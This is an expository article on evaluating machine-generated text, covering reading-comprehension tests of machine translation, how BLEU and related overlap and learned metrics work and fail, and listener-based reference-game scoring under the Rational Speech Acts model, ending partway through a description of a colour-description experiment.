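# Evaluating generated text by whether a listener can answer questions about it

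## What is a comprehension test of generated text?

A comprehension test of generated text measures how much someone can learn from a text written by a computer. People now act on many kinds of computer-written text, such as translations, summaries of long documents, weather reports made from tables of measurements, and captions for photographs. Each has a source, which is the document, image or data whose content the text should convey. The text being evaluated is called the candidate text. Evaluators often judge it against a reference text, which a person has written for the same source.

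The cheapest way to evaluate a candidate text is to have a program compare it with the reference. Overlap metrics count the word sequences (n-grams) that the two texts share. BLEU is the dominant one in machine translation, and ROUGE is common in summarisation. Researchers can also ask people to rate the text. Raters of translations usually judge adequacy, meaning how much of the original content the translation preserves, and fluency, meaning how well it reads. In *Evaluation of Text Generation*, Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) call human evaluation the field's gold standard, but they say that it is expensive and that procedures differ so much between studies that results are hard to compare.

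In a comprehension test of generated text, a listener answers a set of questions about the source using only the generated text. The listener is either a human reader or a model in the reader's place (a simulated listener). A comprehension test differs from a helpfulness judgement, which is a person's opinion of how useful a text is and can differ a good deal from what that person understood.

### From source to score

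Suppose a program translates a hospital notice from Czech into English. A careful human translation, the reference text, reads: "The blood-test clinic is closed on Monday. Patients booked for Monday should come on Tuesday at the same time, without eating beforehand." The program's version is identical except that it replaces "without eating beforehand" with "not before eating." An overlap metric would give it a high score, but a patient who follows it will eat breakfast and spoil the test.

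To build a comprehension test, someone who can read the Czech notice writes questions about it, together with the correct answers. Ten English speakers then answer them from the candidate text. Ten others get the questions and no notice at all. The accuracy of this second group is the no-text baseline, which shows what people already knew or could guess. Invented results might look like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Correct without any text | Correct with the candidate text |
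|---|---|---|---|
| On which day is the clinic closed? | Monday | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| When should a patient booked for Monday come? | Tuesday, same time | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| May the patient have breakfast first? | No | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All questions | | 14 of 30 (47%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The candidate text scores 70%, which is 23 points above the baseline. The baseline is high because the second question gives away the answer to the first, and because many people know that some blood tests require fasting. The total score does not show that readers of the notice did worse on the third question than people who had read nothing.

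If the program had dropped the final phrase altogether, a careful reader would have replied that the notice did not contain the answer. This reply, called an abstention, earns no mark here because the source does contain the answer. But it is a much safer failure, because a patient who knows that something is missing can ring the hospital.

### Reading tests for machine translation

The method developed in machine translation, and one of its first careful trials took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, gave 64 technical staff eight passages from a Russian engineering journal, half in human translation and half in a machine translation by IBM. Two electrical engineers had written 41 multiple-choice questions from the Russian originals. Guessing would yield about 10 correct answers,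 but a separate group of 27 who saw no translation averaged 14.6, which Pfafflin used as the baseline. Readers averaged 32.7 correct answers with the human translations and 28.4 with the machine translations, so the gain over the baseline was about three quarters as large with the machine translations. When another group could look back at the passages while answering, the averages were 34.1 and 32.2, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

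The readers' opinions of the machine translations were far harsher than their comprehension scores. Of the readers who gave an opinion, 87% called the human translations adequate, while only 10% said the same of the machine translations. Pfafflin suspected that bad grammar had annoyed the readers, but also that the machine translations took more effort to read. The reading times support the second explanation, since readers spent 4.6 minutes per passage on the machine translations and 3.7 on the human ones.

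Writing questions is slow, but they can be borrowed from a language examination. Tomita, Shirai and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluation of MT Systems by TOEFL*, took passages from a guide to TOEFL, an English examination for foreign applicants to North American universities. They translated the passages with three commercial English-to-Japanese systems and tested 60 Japanese students, 20 per system, on the output. The best system earned an estimated TOEFL score of 477 out of 677, and the other two scored in the same range. The difficulties they met are more instructive than the scores. One student answered 28 of 30 questions correctly and another only 19 from the same system's output, so an average over 20 readers was unreliable. Not all the students tried hard, because the output was painful to read, and scores rose markedly in a second round with prizes. Some systems also left English words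 untranslated, such as the name of the bacterium *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, and students could match these to the same words in the questions without understanding the surrounding sentences.

Fuji (1999), in *Evaluation Experiment for Reading Comprehension of Machine Translation Outputs*, wanted to know which improvements to a system would help readers most. Fuji prepared seven versions of each text, from raw machine output through successive manual corrections to a human translation, and divided about 500 Japanese students among them. On a passage about coffee and heart attacks, the share of correct answers jumped between two successive versions, from below about 60% to above about 75%, while the students' ratings of comprehensibility rose gradually over all seven. Many students who read the middle versions found the text incomprehensible but still answered most of the questions correctly.

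A comprehension score also depends on who the listener is. In *Evaluation Method for Determining Groups of Users Who Find MT "Useful"*, Fuji, Hatanaka and colleagues (2001) tested Japanese readers with 40 questions from TOEIC, another English examination. With machine translation alone, readers averaged about 20 correct answers whatever their level of English. Readers with a TOEIC score above about 695 did significantly better with the English original. Weaker readers gained nothing from the translation alone but did gain from having it beside the original.

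Later researchers wrote their own questions. For *Quiz-Based Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Berka, Černý and Bojar (2011) collected English texts of one to three sentences and wrote 376 yes/no questions about them in Czech. Readers could also reply that they could not tell, which counted as correct only if the original text didn't give the answer either. Readers of four systems' translations answered 79.5% of the questions correctly. That score is less impressive than it looks, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 51%, and no group answered without the text to show what readers already knew. Surprisingly, TectoMT, a system built on deep syntactic analysis, came first with 81.5%, although it had come last of the four in the official human ranking at WMT 2010, a translation competition all four had entered.

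Yes/no questions are easy to mark but also easy to guess. In *A Reading Comprehension Corpus for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Scarton and Specia instead used open questions about German documents translated into English. They marked every answer by hand, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for one that added something incorrect, 0.5 for one that left out something important, 0.25 for one that did both, and 0 for a wrong answer. Agreement between test takers who had read the same texts was mostly modest. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.19 to 0.58 across ten sets of documents.

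In 1992, the US defence research agency ARPA (also known as DARPA) used a multiple-choice comprehension test to compare the translation systems it was funding. According to White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, the materials for that year's evaluation were difficult and labour-intensive to develop, and the agency began trying out simpler ratings of adequacy and fluency by people who knew only English. ARPA kept the comprehension test as one of three measures, but it was the weakest at distinguishing between systems. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, measured this with an F-ratio, the variance between the systems' average scores divided by the average variance within each system. For the research systems, the F-ratio was 0.76 for comprehension, 4.89 for adequacy and 7.47 for fluency. Part of the reason is that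 the comprehension test produced less data. The same thirty people, reading the same passages, gave 3,000 answers to comprehension questions and more than 20,000 ratings.

A more sensitive measure is not necessarily a better one, and Pfafflin had already warned that ratings might separate translation methods whose differences hardly matter to the user. But developers needed quick results, and automatic scores were even faster than ratings because a program can score every new version of a system against the same references. Scarton and Specia say that people usually prefer automatic scores because of limits on time and budget.

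### Checking one measure against another

Anyone who replaces an expensive measure with a cheap one has to show that the two agree. Testing a metric in this way is called meta-evaluation, and the standard is usually human judgement or human performance. Four statistics are common:

- Pearson's *r* is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line.
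- Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks instead of scores.
- Kendall's *τ* is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that both put in the same order. Without ties it equals (*τ* + 1)/2.

Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, carried out such a check on gap filling, a substitute for comprehension questions. A program deletes some of the words from a sentence in a professional translation. A reader then tries to restore them, using the machine translation as a hint, and the score is the share of gaps filled correctly. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The program deleted the words hardest to predict, those at positions with the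 highest entropy, −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is a language model's probability that word *x* belongs in the gap.

Sixty readers worked through 36 problems each, at about a minute per problem. Without a hint they filled 19% of these gaps, and with a machine translation 58%, so the translations plainly helped. Thirty other readers answered open questions on the same 36 German documents, in the translations of four systems or of a professional. The systems' scores were as follows:

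| System | Questionnaire | Gap filling | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.753 | 0.592 | 0.306 |
| Bing | 0.709 | 0.618 | 0.281 |
| Systran | 0.680 | 0.569 | 0.203 |
| Homebrew Moses | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.241 |

Gap filling and the questionnaire rank five of the six pairs of systems the same way, differing only on Google and Bing. The pairwise accuracy is 0.83, with *τ* = 0.67, *ρ* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.76. Forcada and colleagues took this broad agreement as support for gap filling, the cheaper method. BLEU also matches the questionnaire on five of the six pairs, differing only in that it ranks Systran below the homebrew system. Four systems are too few to tell a good substitute from a mediocre one, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Giving credit for synonyms in gap filling even moved Systran ahead of Google.

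All these figures describe system-level agreement, meaning agreement on the ranking of whole systems. For item-level agreement, which concerns single texts, Forcada and colleagues found only a low correlation between the two methods. This pattern is common, and averaging explains much of it. If one system is truly 5 points better than another, and scores on single texts scatter around each system's average with a standard deviation of 20 points, the better system will score higher on a single text about 57% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. Its average over 400 texts will almost always be higher. A metric can therefore rank systems well but be poor at predicting whether a particular notice will mislead its reader.

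Averaging removes only random error. If a metric undervalues a system's style on every text, the average will be just as wrong. Researchers have often suspected that BLEU undervalues rule-based systems in this way. Forcada and colleagues also explained their low item-level figure by noting that only one reader had answered the questions for each translated document, and that the sentence with the gaps often had nothing to do with those questions.

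### What language models changed

Until recently, a comprehension test needed people to write the questions, answer them and mark the answers. Language models can now do all three. *Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions* (Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues, 2021) uses a model called T5 to write and answer the questions. T5 picks phrases from the reference translation to serve as correct answers, writes a question for each, and then answers the questions from the candidate text. The score is the average similarity between each of the *k* correct answers *a*ⱼ and T5's answer *ã*ⱼ, (1/*k*) Σ *D*(*a*ⱼ, *ã*ⱼ), where *D* compares the two as strings of characters or words.

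In one example, the reference text says that Salahudin sent the sick Richard some plum fruit, but the machine translation has "some aloof" instead of the fruit. A question about the gift exposes this error. The translation also spells the sender's name "Salahuddin", so an exact comparison would mark the answer to a question about the sender as wrong. A larger language model can instead judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

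A test with a simulated listener costs only as much as running a program, and the listener needs no prizes to finish a bad translation. But Krubiński and colleagues' design did not allow for unanswerable questions, so their listener could not abstain. The no-text baseline also matters more than it did for Pfafflin's engineers, because the answers may be in a large language model's training data.

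## Why can a text score well on BLEU and still mislead its reader?

Overlap metrics score a text without involving a reader, and one missing word may hardly change the score even when it reverses the meaning. BLEU is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### How BLEU works

BLEU starts with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It uses n-grams of one to four words. Each n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. For example, if the reference contains "milk" once, the candidate "milk milk milk milk" has a single-word precision of 1/4, where without clipping it would have 1. If there are several references, the limit is the n-gram's highest count in any one of them.

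The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour candidates that stop after a few safe words, so the program multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP. For a candidate of length *c* and a reference of length *r*, BP is 1 when *c* > *r* and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* ≤ *r*. The full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

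Here *p*ₙ is the clipped precision for sequences of *n* words. Scores run from 0 to 1, but researchers often multiply them by 100 and call them BLEU points.

Suppose that a medicine leaflet contains the reference "do not take this medicine with milk", and that three systems produce the following candidates:

| Candidate | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "do take this medicine with milk" | 6/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
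| B: "avoid milk when you use this drug" | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |
| C: "do not take the medicine with milk" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

For A, the product of the precisions is 0.4, its fourth root is about 0.80, and the brevity penalty is *e*^(1 − 7/6), or about 0.85. A patient who reads A will think milk is fine. B and C give the right advice, but they score 0 because a single zero precision makes the product zero.

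The result for C is more surprising, since C differs from the reference only in having "the" instead of "this". But "this" is the middle word of the seven, so all four of the reference's four-word sequences contain it, and changing it leaves no matches of that length. Only two of them contain "not". How much an error lowers the score therefore depends on the word's position in the sentence, not on how the error changes the meaning.

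The zeros arise partly from scoring one sentence at a time. BLEU normally adds up the matches and the n-grams over a whole test set before dividing, so a zero precision is rare. For single sentences, programs often smooth the scores, for example by adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction except the first. With that smoothing, the dangerous text, A, still scores highest at 0.71, followed by C at 0.50 and B at 0.19.

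### What ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr change

ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. This suits summaries, which may leave out something important. A contains six of the reference's seven words (a ROUGE-1 of 0.86) and four of its six word pairs (a ROUGE-2 of 0.67), while B contains two of the words and none of the pairs. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. This series is six words long for A and one word long for B.

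METEOR matches single words, including words with the same stem and synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. It combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 10*PR*/(*R* + 9*P*), which gives recall most of the weight. It then reduces the score by up to half if the matching words are scattered. The fraction deducted is 0.5 × (*k*/*m*)³, where *m* is the number of matching words and *k* is the number of unbroken stretches they form. Even if the dictionary accepts "drug" for "medicine", A scores about 0.85 and B about 0.37.

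CIDEr comes from image captioning, where each image usually has several reference captions. It gives a high weight to n-grams that are frequent in the captions of one image and rare in the captions of others, then compares the weighted counts of candidate and reference. This lowers the influence of words like "the", which is useful because rarer words are often more informative. But in a collection of medicine leaflets, it would also lower the influence of "do not take", because nearly every leaflet contains that phrase, even though a very common word like "not" can decide what a warning means.

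### Why the scores go wrong

BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with reference translations, so a correct paraphrase can score no better than a garbled translation. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives a real example from a competition. In the reference, Iran announces that its foreign minister, Kharazi, will boycott a conference after the king of Jordan accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system left out the boycott and produced a garbled sentence about "Kharazi's statements to the conference". Another entry correctly said "will not attend" and used "interfering" for "meddling". The garbled translation shared 27 single words, 20 pairs, 15 triples and 10 four-word sequences with the references, and the correct one shared 24, 19, 15 and 12. By these counts, they are about equally good. Two judges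 gave the garbled translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, and the correct one 5 and 4.

A misleads because it omits "not", and a wrong number can cause the same problem. If a twenty-word instruction has "50 mg" where the reference has "5 mg", nineteen of the twenty words still match. BLEU penalizes deletions especially lightly because they leave no wrong word behind. All six of A's words are in the reference, and only three longer sequences fail to match, those that span the gap where "not" should be. Much of A's lost score comes from the brevity penalty, which can disappear in practice. BLEU calculates this penalty from the total length of all the candidates, so a few wordy translations elsewhere in the test set are enough to cancel it.

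BLEU also gives every word equal weight. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that it makes no difference which word fails to match. In one of their examples, "when" and "taken" appeared in no reference, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not have changed the score. Word order matters only inside the matching sequences. If a candidate of *k* words has *b* matching pairs, cutting it wherever a pair fails to match leaves *k* − *b* pieces, which can be rearranged in (*k* − *b*)! ways without lowering the score. The same eighteen-word example has 8!, or 40,320, such orderings, including one that begins "which will he was". Translations closer to the reference have fewer of these, so this was a bigger problem in 2006 than it is with today's fluent systems.

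Any source has many acceptable translations or summaries, but a test set holds only a few of them. BLEU's designers meant to handle paraphrase by using several references, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that researchers had come to use only one. Adding references helps with synonyms, but it also gives a bad candidate more chances to match. If one reference has "carry him" and another has "take him", a candidate that uses both verbs for one action gets credit for both. References can also be wrong. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) quotes one from a restaurant dataset that reads "Fifth Floor does not allow childs", and a system that produced the same sentence would match it perfectly.

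The last cause is that overlap metrics ignore who the reader is, which would remain a problem even if a program could measure shared meaning exactly. "Concomitant ingestion of milk is contraindicated" means the same as the reference, but many patients would not understand it, though a pharmacist would. Another patient may want to know whether yoghurt counts as milk. The reference does not contain the answer, so a candidate could match it word for word without answering that patient's question.

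### How well BLEU agrees with human judgement

BLEU's designers at IBM reported in 2002 that its scores for five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with human judgements. But in the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, the entry that people ranked first of seven for Arabic-to-English translation came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, without seeing the Arabic. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, most of them tuned to raise their BLEU scores.

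Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated *R*², the square of Pearson's *r*, between BLEU and the human ratings. Across the six similar systems, it was 0.87 for adequacy and 0.74 for fluency. Including the seventh entry lowered these values to 0.14 and 0.002. Because the seventh entry was unusual in having been edited by people, they also tested Systran, a rule-based program, against two statistical systems on French texts from the European Parliament. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in different ways.

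A translation should closely follow the content of its source text, but systems that write from data have more freedom. Novikova and colleagues tested whether automatic metrics agree with human ratings of such systems' output. They took 2,460 descriptions of restaurants and hotels, which three systems had written from short lists of facts across three datasets. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality, and the researchers compared the median ratings with 21 automatic metrics. On single texts, the highest correlation for any word-based metric was a Spearman's *ρ* of 0.30, for a single-word version of BLEU. The number of words per sentence did slightly better, at 0.33. One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". The median human rating was 6, but the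 overlap metrics averaged 1.4 when converted to the same scale.

The human ratings partly explain these low correlations. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other (intraclass correlation of 0.45), and no metric can closely match noisy ratings. Most texts were also rated highly, with 79% receiving a 5 or 6 for informativeness, which left few clear differences to detect. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 on texts with low informativeness ratings, so the metrics were better at identifying bad texts than at distinguishing decent texts from excellent ones. Novikova and colleagues also found the metrics reliable for comparing whole systems, though each dataset had only two.

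A single study may be atypical, so Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter treats BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as viral load, which stands in for a patient's health. The review uses a medical classification in which a correlation of 0.85 or more is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium, and anything lower is too weak to rely on. Most correlations for machine translation were medium or high when BLEU scored whole systems, but they were poor when it scored single translations. Correlations for other kinds of text generation were poor for both systems and single texts.

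The correlation between BLEU and human judgments also varied greatly between very similar tests. Each year from 2007 to 2016, the WMT competition compared BLEU with human rankings of systems translating news between English and German. For German to English, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, then fell to 0.22 in 2014. A researcher who relies on BLEU for a new test therefore has little idea how well it will work.

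Nearly all of these correlations compare BLEU with people's opinions, so even the favourable ones for translation are weak evidence about what readers understood. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts. All its correlations were low or negative, but a single paper on the narrow problem of generating phrases that pick out an object can't settle the matter.

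By 2019 the correlations at WMT looked much better, typically above 0.8. Mathur and colleagues showed that some of this came from outliers, meaning systems much better or worse than all the others. Almost any metric will give a terrible system a low score, and one such system can raise Pearson's *r* greatly. They removed the systems whose human scores were far from the median. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when they removed two of the eleven systems. For English to German, it fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

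Researchers usually want to know whether a new system is better than the previous one, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When the two BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people preferred one of the systems in half of the cases. When the scores differed significantly by up to 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half of the cases. Even at 3 to 5 points, people judged about a quarter of the pairs to be similar in quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and human judgements confirmed gains of that size only about half the time.

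### Where overlap metrics do work

These findings count less against BLEU's original purpose than against how people later used it. Its designers wanted developers to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" quickly, and Reiter concludes that the evidence supports this use for machine translation.

Overlap metrics also do well when there is only one natural way to phrase the right answer. For *CUS-QA* (2025), Libovický, Helcl and colleagues asked native speakers to write questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not elsewhere. Most of the correct answers are short noun phrases of about 20 to 30 characters, often names. Five language models answered the text questions, in the local language and in English, and two people judged whether each answer was correct. Libovický and colleagues then compared these judgements with several metrics, including chrF, which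 counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. The system-level figures are averages over the six combinations of country and language:

| Metric | System level, Pearson | System level, Spearman | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.88 | 0.73 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Language model as judge | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

All three overlap metrics have Pearson correlations above 0.85, which is high on Reiter's scale. Only chrF also has a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks alone, above 0.85. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's *ρ* from 1 to 0.9, so small differences in the Spearman column mean little. The strongest model was also often 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the others, and a gap that large tends to raise Pearson's *r*, as Mathur and colleagues described.

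Agreement on single answers was clearly weaker. Libovický and colleagues attribute the good system-level results to the many names in the answers, which either match or don't. Leaflets, summaries and news reports can be worded in far more ways, so the system-level results give little reason for confidence there.

### What embedding-based and learned metrics repair

Newer metrics compare words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so that "medicine" and "drug" get similar vectors in similar sentences. To compute recall, it pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the candidate and averages the similarities. If the reference has *m* words with vectors *x*ᵢ, and the candidate's words have vectors *y*ⱼ, the recall is (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), where cos is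 the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Precision is the same average taken over the candidate's words, each paired with the most similar word of the reference, and the final score combines the two.

This largely solves the problem of paraphrase for B, whose words no longer need to match exactly, but it does much less about the missing "not" in A. Suppose A's six words each have a similarity of 0.98 to their counterparts in the reference, and the best match for "not" is only 0.60. Precision is then 0.98, and recall is (6 × 0.98 + 0.60)/7, or 0.93, because the missing "not" is only one weak match among seven. B can score higher than A only if its looser wording reaches an even higher average similarity.

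COMET goes further by using a neural network trained on translations that people had rated. The network predicts a rating from the source, the candidate and the reference together. If the raters penalized missing negations severely, the network can learn to do the same, which a fixed formula for matching words cannot. How well it learns this depends on how many such errors the training data contain and how the raters scored them.

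Metrics of both types agree with people better than BLEU does on translation. In Mathur and colleagues' data for English to German, with the outliers removed, BLEU's correlation was 0.81, against 0.92 for YiSi-1, which compares embeddings, and 0.93 for ESIM, a trained model. They recommended replacing BLEU with YiSi-1, ESIM or chrF. But when they compared five metrics on pairs of systems, more than half of the wrong decisions that any one of them made were common to all five. The newer approach is also not always better. On the short answers in CUS-QA, BERTScore correlated less well with human judgements than chrF and ROUGE-L did, and for questions about photographs its average correlation was slightly negative.

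### Current use

By 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), the field expected BLEU in papers on translation and ROUGE in papers on summarisation. This had hardly changed by 2025. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the most common text-generation tasks. About 95% of these used automatic metrics. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on machine translation. COMET rose to second place in 2022 but was still behind BLEU in 2025. Researchers mostly add newer metrics to BLEU and ROUGE instead of replacing them.

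Work on languages with little training data also depends on BLEU. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that 61% of the studies it reviewed used BLEU and 9% used ROUGE. More than half of the reviewed studies were about translation, which explains much of the gap.

The biggest change is that researchers now use language models to judge texts. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers did this before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the models' judgments with people's. Where researchers did compare them, the judgments agreed reasonably well on overall quality but much less well on specific criteria such as fluency.

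### Similarity and understanding

Even a better similarity metric compares the candidate with a reference text that the reader never sees. A patient, for example, has to work out what to do from the candidate alone. If its wording is ambiguous, the patient may choose the wrong reading even though the right one closely matches the reference.

Training a metric on human ratings doesn't remove this difficulty, because raters often already know what the text is supposed to say. In the NIST evaluation, the judges read the reference before they rated a translation for adequacy. Someone who has just read "do not take this medicine with milk" can recognise the intended meaning in a clumsy translation that would baffle a patient. The rating scale can also hide a fatal error. NIST's judges were to give 4 out of 5 to a translation that expressed "most" of the reference's meaning, and a judge could reasonably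 give that score to translation A, which has the right medicine, the right drink and six of the seven words. Pfafflin's readers made the opposite mistake, rating translations as inadequate even when they had largely understood them. A metric that predicted either group's ratings perfectly would reproduce that group's mistakes.

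## How does a listener's choice among alternatives measure a text?

The most direct way to involve a reader is to offer a choice, as in a reference game. A speaker describes one of several objects, the target, and a listener who sees the same objects but doesn't know which is the target tries to pick it out. The other objects are called distractors. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, preferred this task to ordinary image captioning, which they called "subjective and ill-posed" because any picture has so many valid descriptions. In a reference game, a description such as "the man who is touching his head" succeeds if the listener picks the right man.

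Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, had already used such a game to compare 15 systems that decide which properties of a person or a piece of furniture to mention. In each of two experiments, 30 people read the descriptions and clicked on the matching picture, 2,250 times in all. Descriptions that were more like human ones did not help people find the target faster or more accurately. The only significant correlation between a similarity metric and people's performance was 0.54, and it was in the wrong direction. People took longer to read descriptions from systems that scored better on NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer n-grams.

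Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019) explained in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* why a listener's choice should count as a measure of quality. People use language to convey information, and listeners form beliefs from what they hear, so a text succeeds to the extent that the listener's beliefs afterwards match what the speaker meant to convey. They treat the text-generating system as the speaker and express this match as a number.

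### From beliefs to a score

The calculation starts with a list of possible states of the world, such as "the target is the left-hand object". The speaker's beliefs are a probability distribution *S*(*w*) over these states. The listener's beliefs after reading the text *u* are another distribution, *L*(*w* | *u*). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the listener's distribution is from the speaker's:

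*D*(*S* ‖ *L*) = Σ *S*(*w*) log [*S*(*w*) / *L*(*w* | *u*)]

The sum runs over all the states. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so a lower score is better. The speaker's beliefs are the standard, and the listener's are the approximation.

A weather forecast shows why it is useful to compare whole distributions. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If "rain is likely" leaves the reader believing 80%, the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.03 with natural logarithms. If "it will rain" leaves the reader 99% sure, the divergence is about 0.78. Both texts lead the reader to expect rain, but the second makes the reader far too confident.

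In a reference game the speaker knows the target, so *S* is 1 for the true state *w*\* and 0 for every other state. All the terms with *S*(*w*) = 0 drop out of the sum, which leaves one:

*D*(*S* ‖ *L*) = 1 × log [1 / *L*(*w*\* | *u*)] = −log *L*(*w*\* | *u*)

The score is now minus the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the right answer. For a game with three objects, it works out as follows:

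| Listener's probability for the target | Score, −log *L* | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | The listener is fairly sure of the right object |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | The listener knows no more than before |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | The listener is nearly sure of a wrong object |

A listener with no text and no reason to favour any object would also give the target a probability of 1/3. The score of 1.10 is therefore a no-text baseline, and a text with a higher score is worse than no text. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lowering the target's probability from 1/3 to 0.05 adds 1.90 to the score, while raising it to 0.8 subtracts only 0.88.

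A person who clicks on the wrong object has in effect given the target a probability of 0, which makes *D*, minus the logarithm of that probability, infinite. Newman and colleagues instead reported *e*^(−*D*), the listener's probability for the target. This puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, like those of most overlap metrics, but removes the extra penalty for confident mistakes.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

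The score comes from the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, a mathematical account of how speakers choose words and how listeners interpret them. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use only one word.

A literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square and divides the probability equally between the blue square and the blue circle. The speaker anticipates this and prefers words with a high utility, defined as log *L*(*w*\* | *u*) − *C*(*u*). Here *L*(*w*\* | *u*) is the probability that the literal listener gives the intended object *w*\* after hearing the word *u*, and *C*(*u*) is the word's cost, such as its length. If the speaker means the blue circle, that probability is 1 for "circle" and 1/2 for "blue".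 With equal costs and the model's standard settings, the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so the speaker uses each half the time.

A pragmatic listener infers what a speaker means from how the speaker tends to choose words. The speaker would say "blue" with probability 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, so a listener who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of 0.6. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

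Newman and colleagues' score is the speaker's utility with the sign reversed and the cost term left out. They judge what a speaker has said with the same quantity that RSA uses to predict what a speaker will say. To compute the score, an evaluator needs only a listener, human or simulated, whose beliefs can be measured, so the score doesn't depend on whether people reason the way RSA describes. This matters because RSA's account of listeners has been challenged. In three web experiments with reference games, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that RSA predicted listeners' choices no better than a simple model based on literal meaning and on how likely people were to refer to each object.

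### The experiment with colours

Newman and colleagues tested the score on a game that Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *Colors in Context*, had devised. Two people see the same three colour swatches, and one of them describes the target to the other in a chat box. Newman and colleagues chose 360 contexts, each consisting of three swatches with one marked as the target. They then collected three kinds of descriptions from crowdworkers:

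- Descriptive texts (1,912) fit only the target. The researchers kept a text only if at least two of three other workers picked the target after reading it.
- Ambiguous texts (1,343) fit the target and at least one other swatch, such as "blue" when there is both a dark and a light blue.
- Misleading texts (1,909) fit a distractor and not the target.

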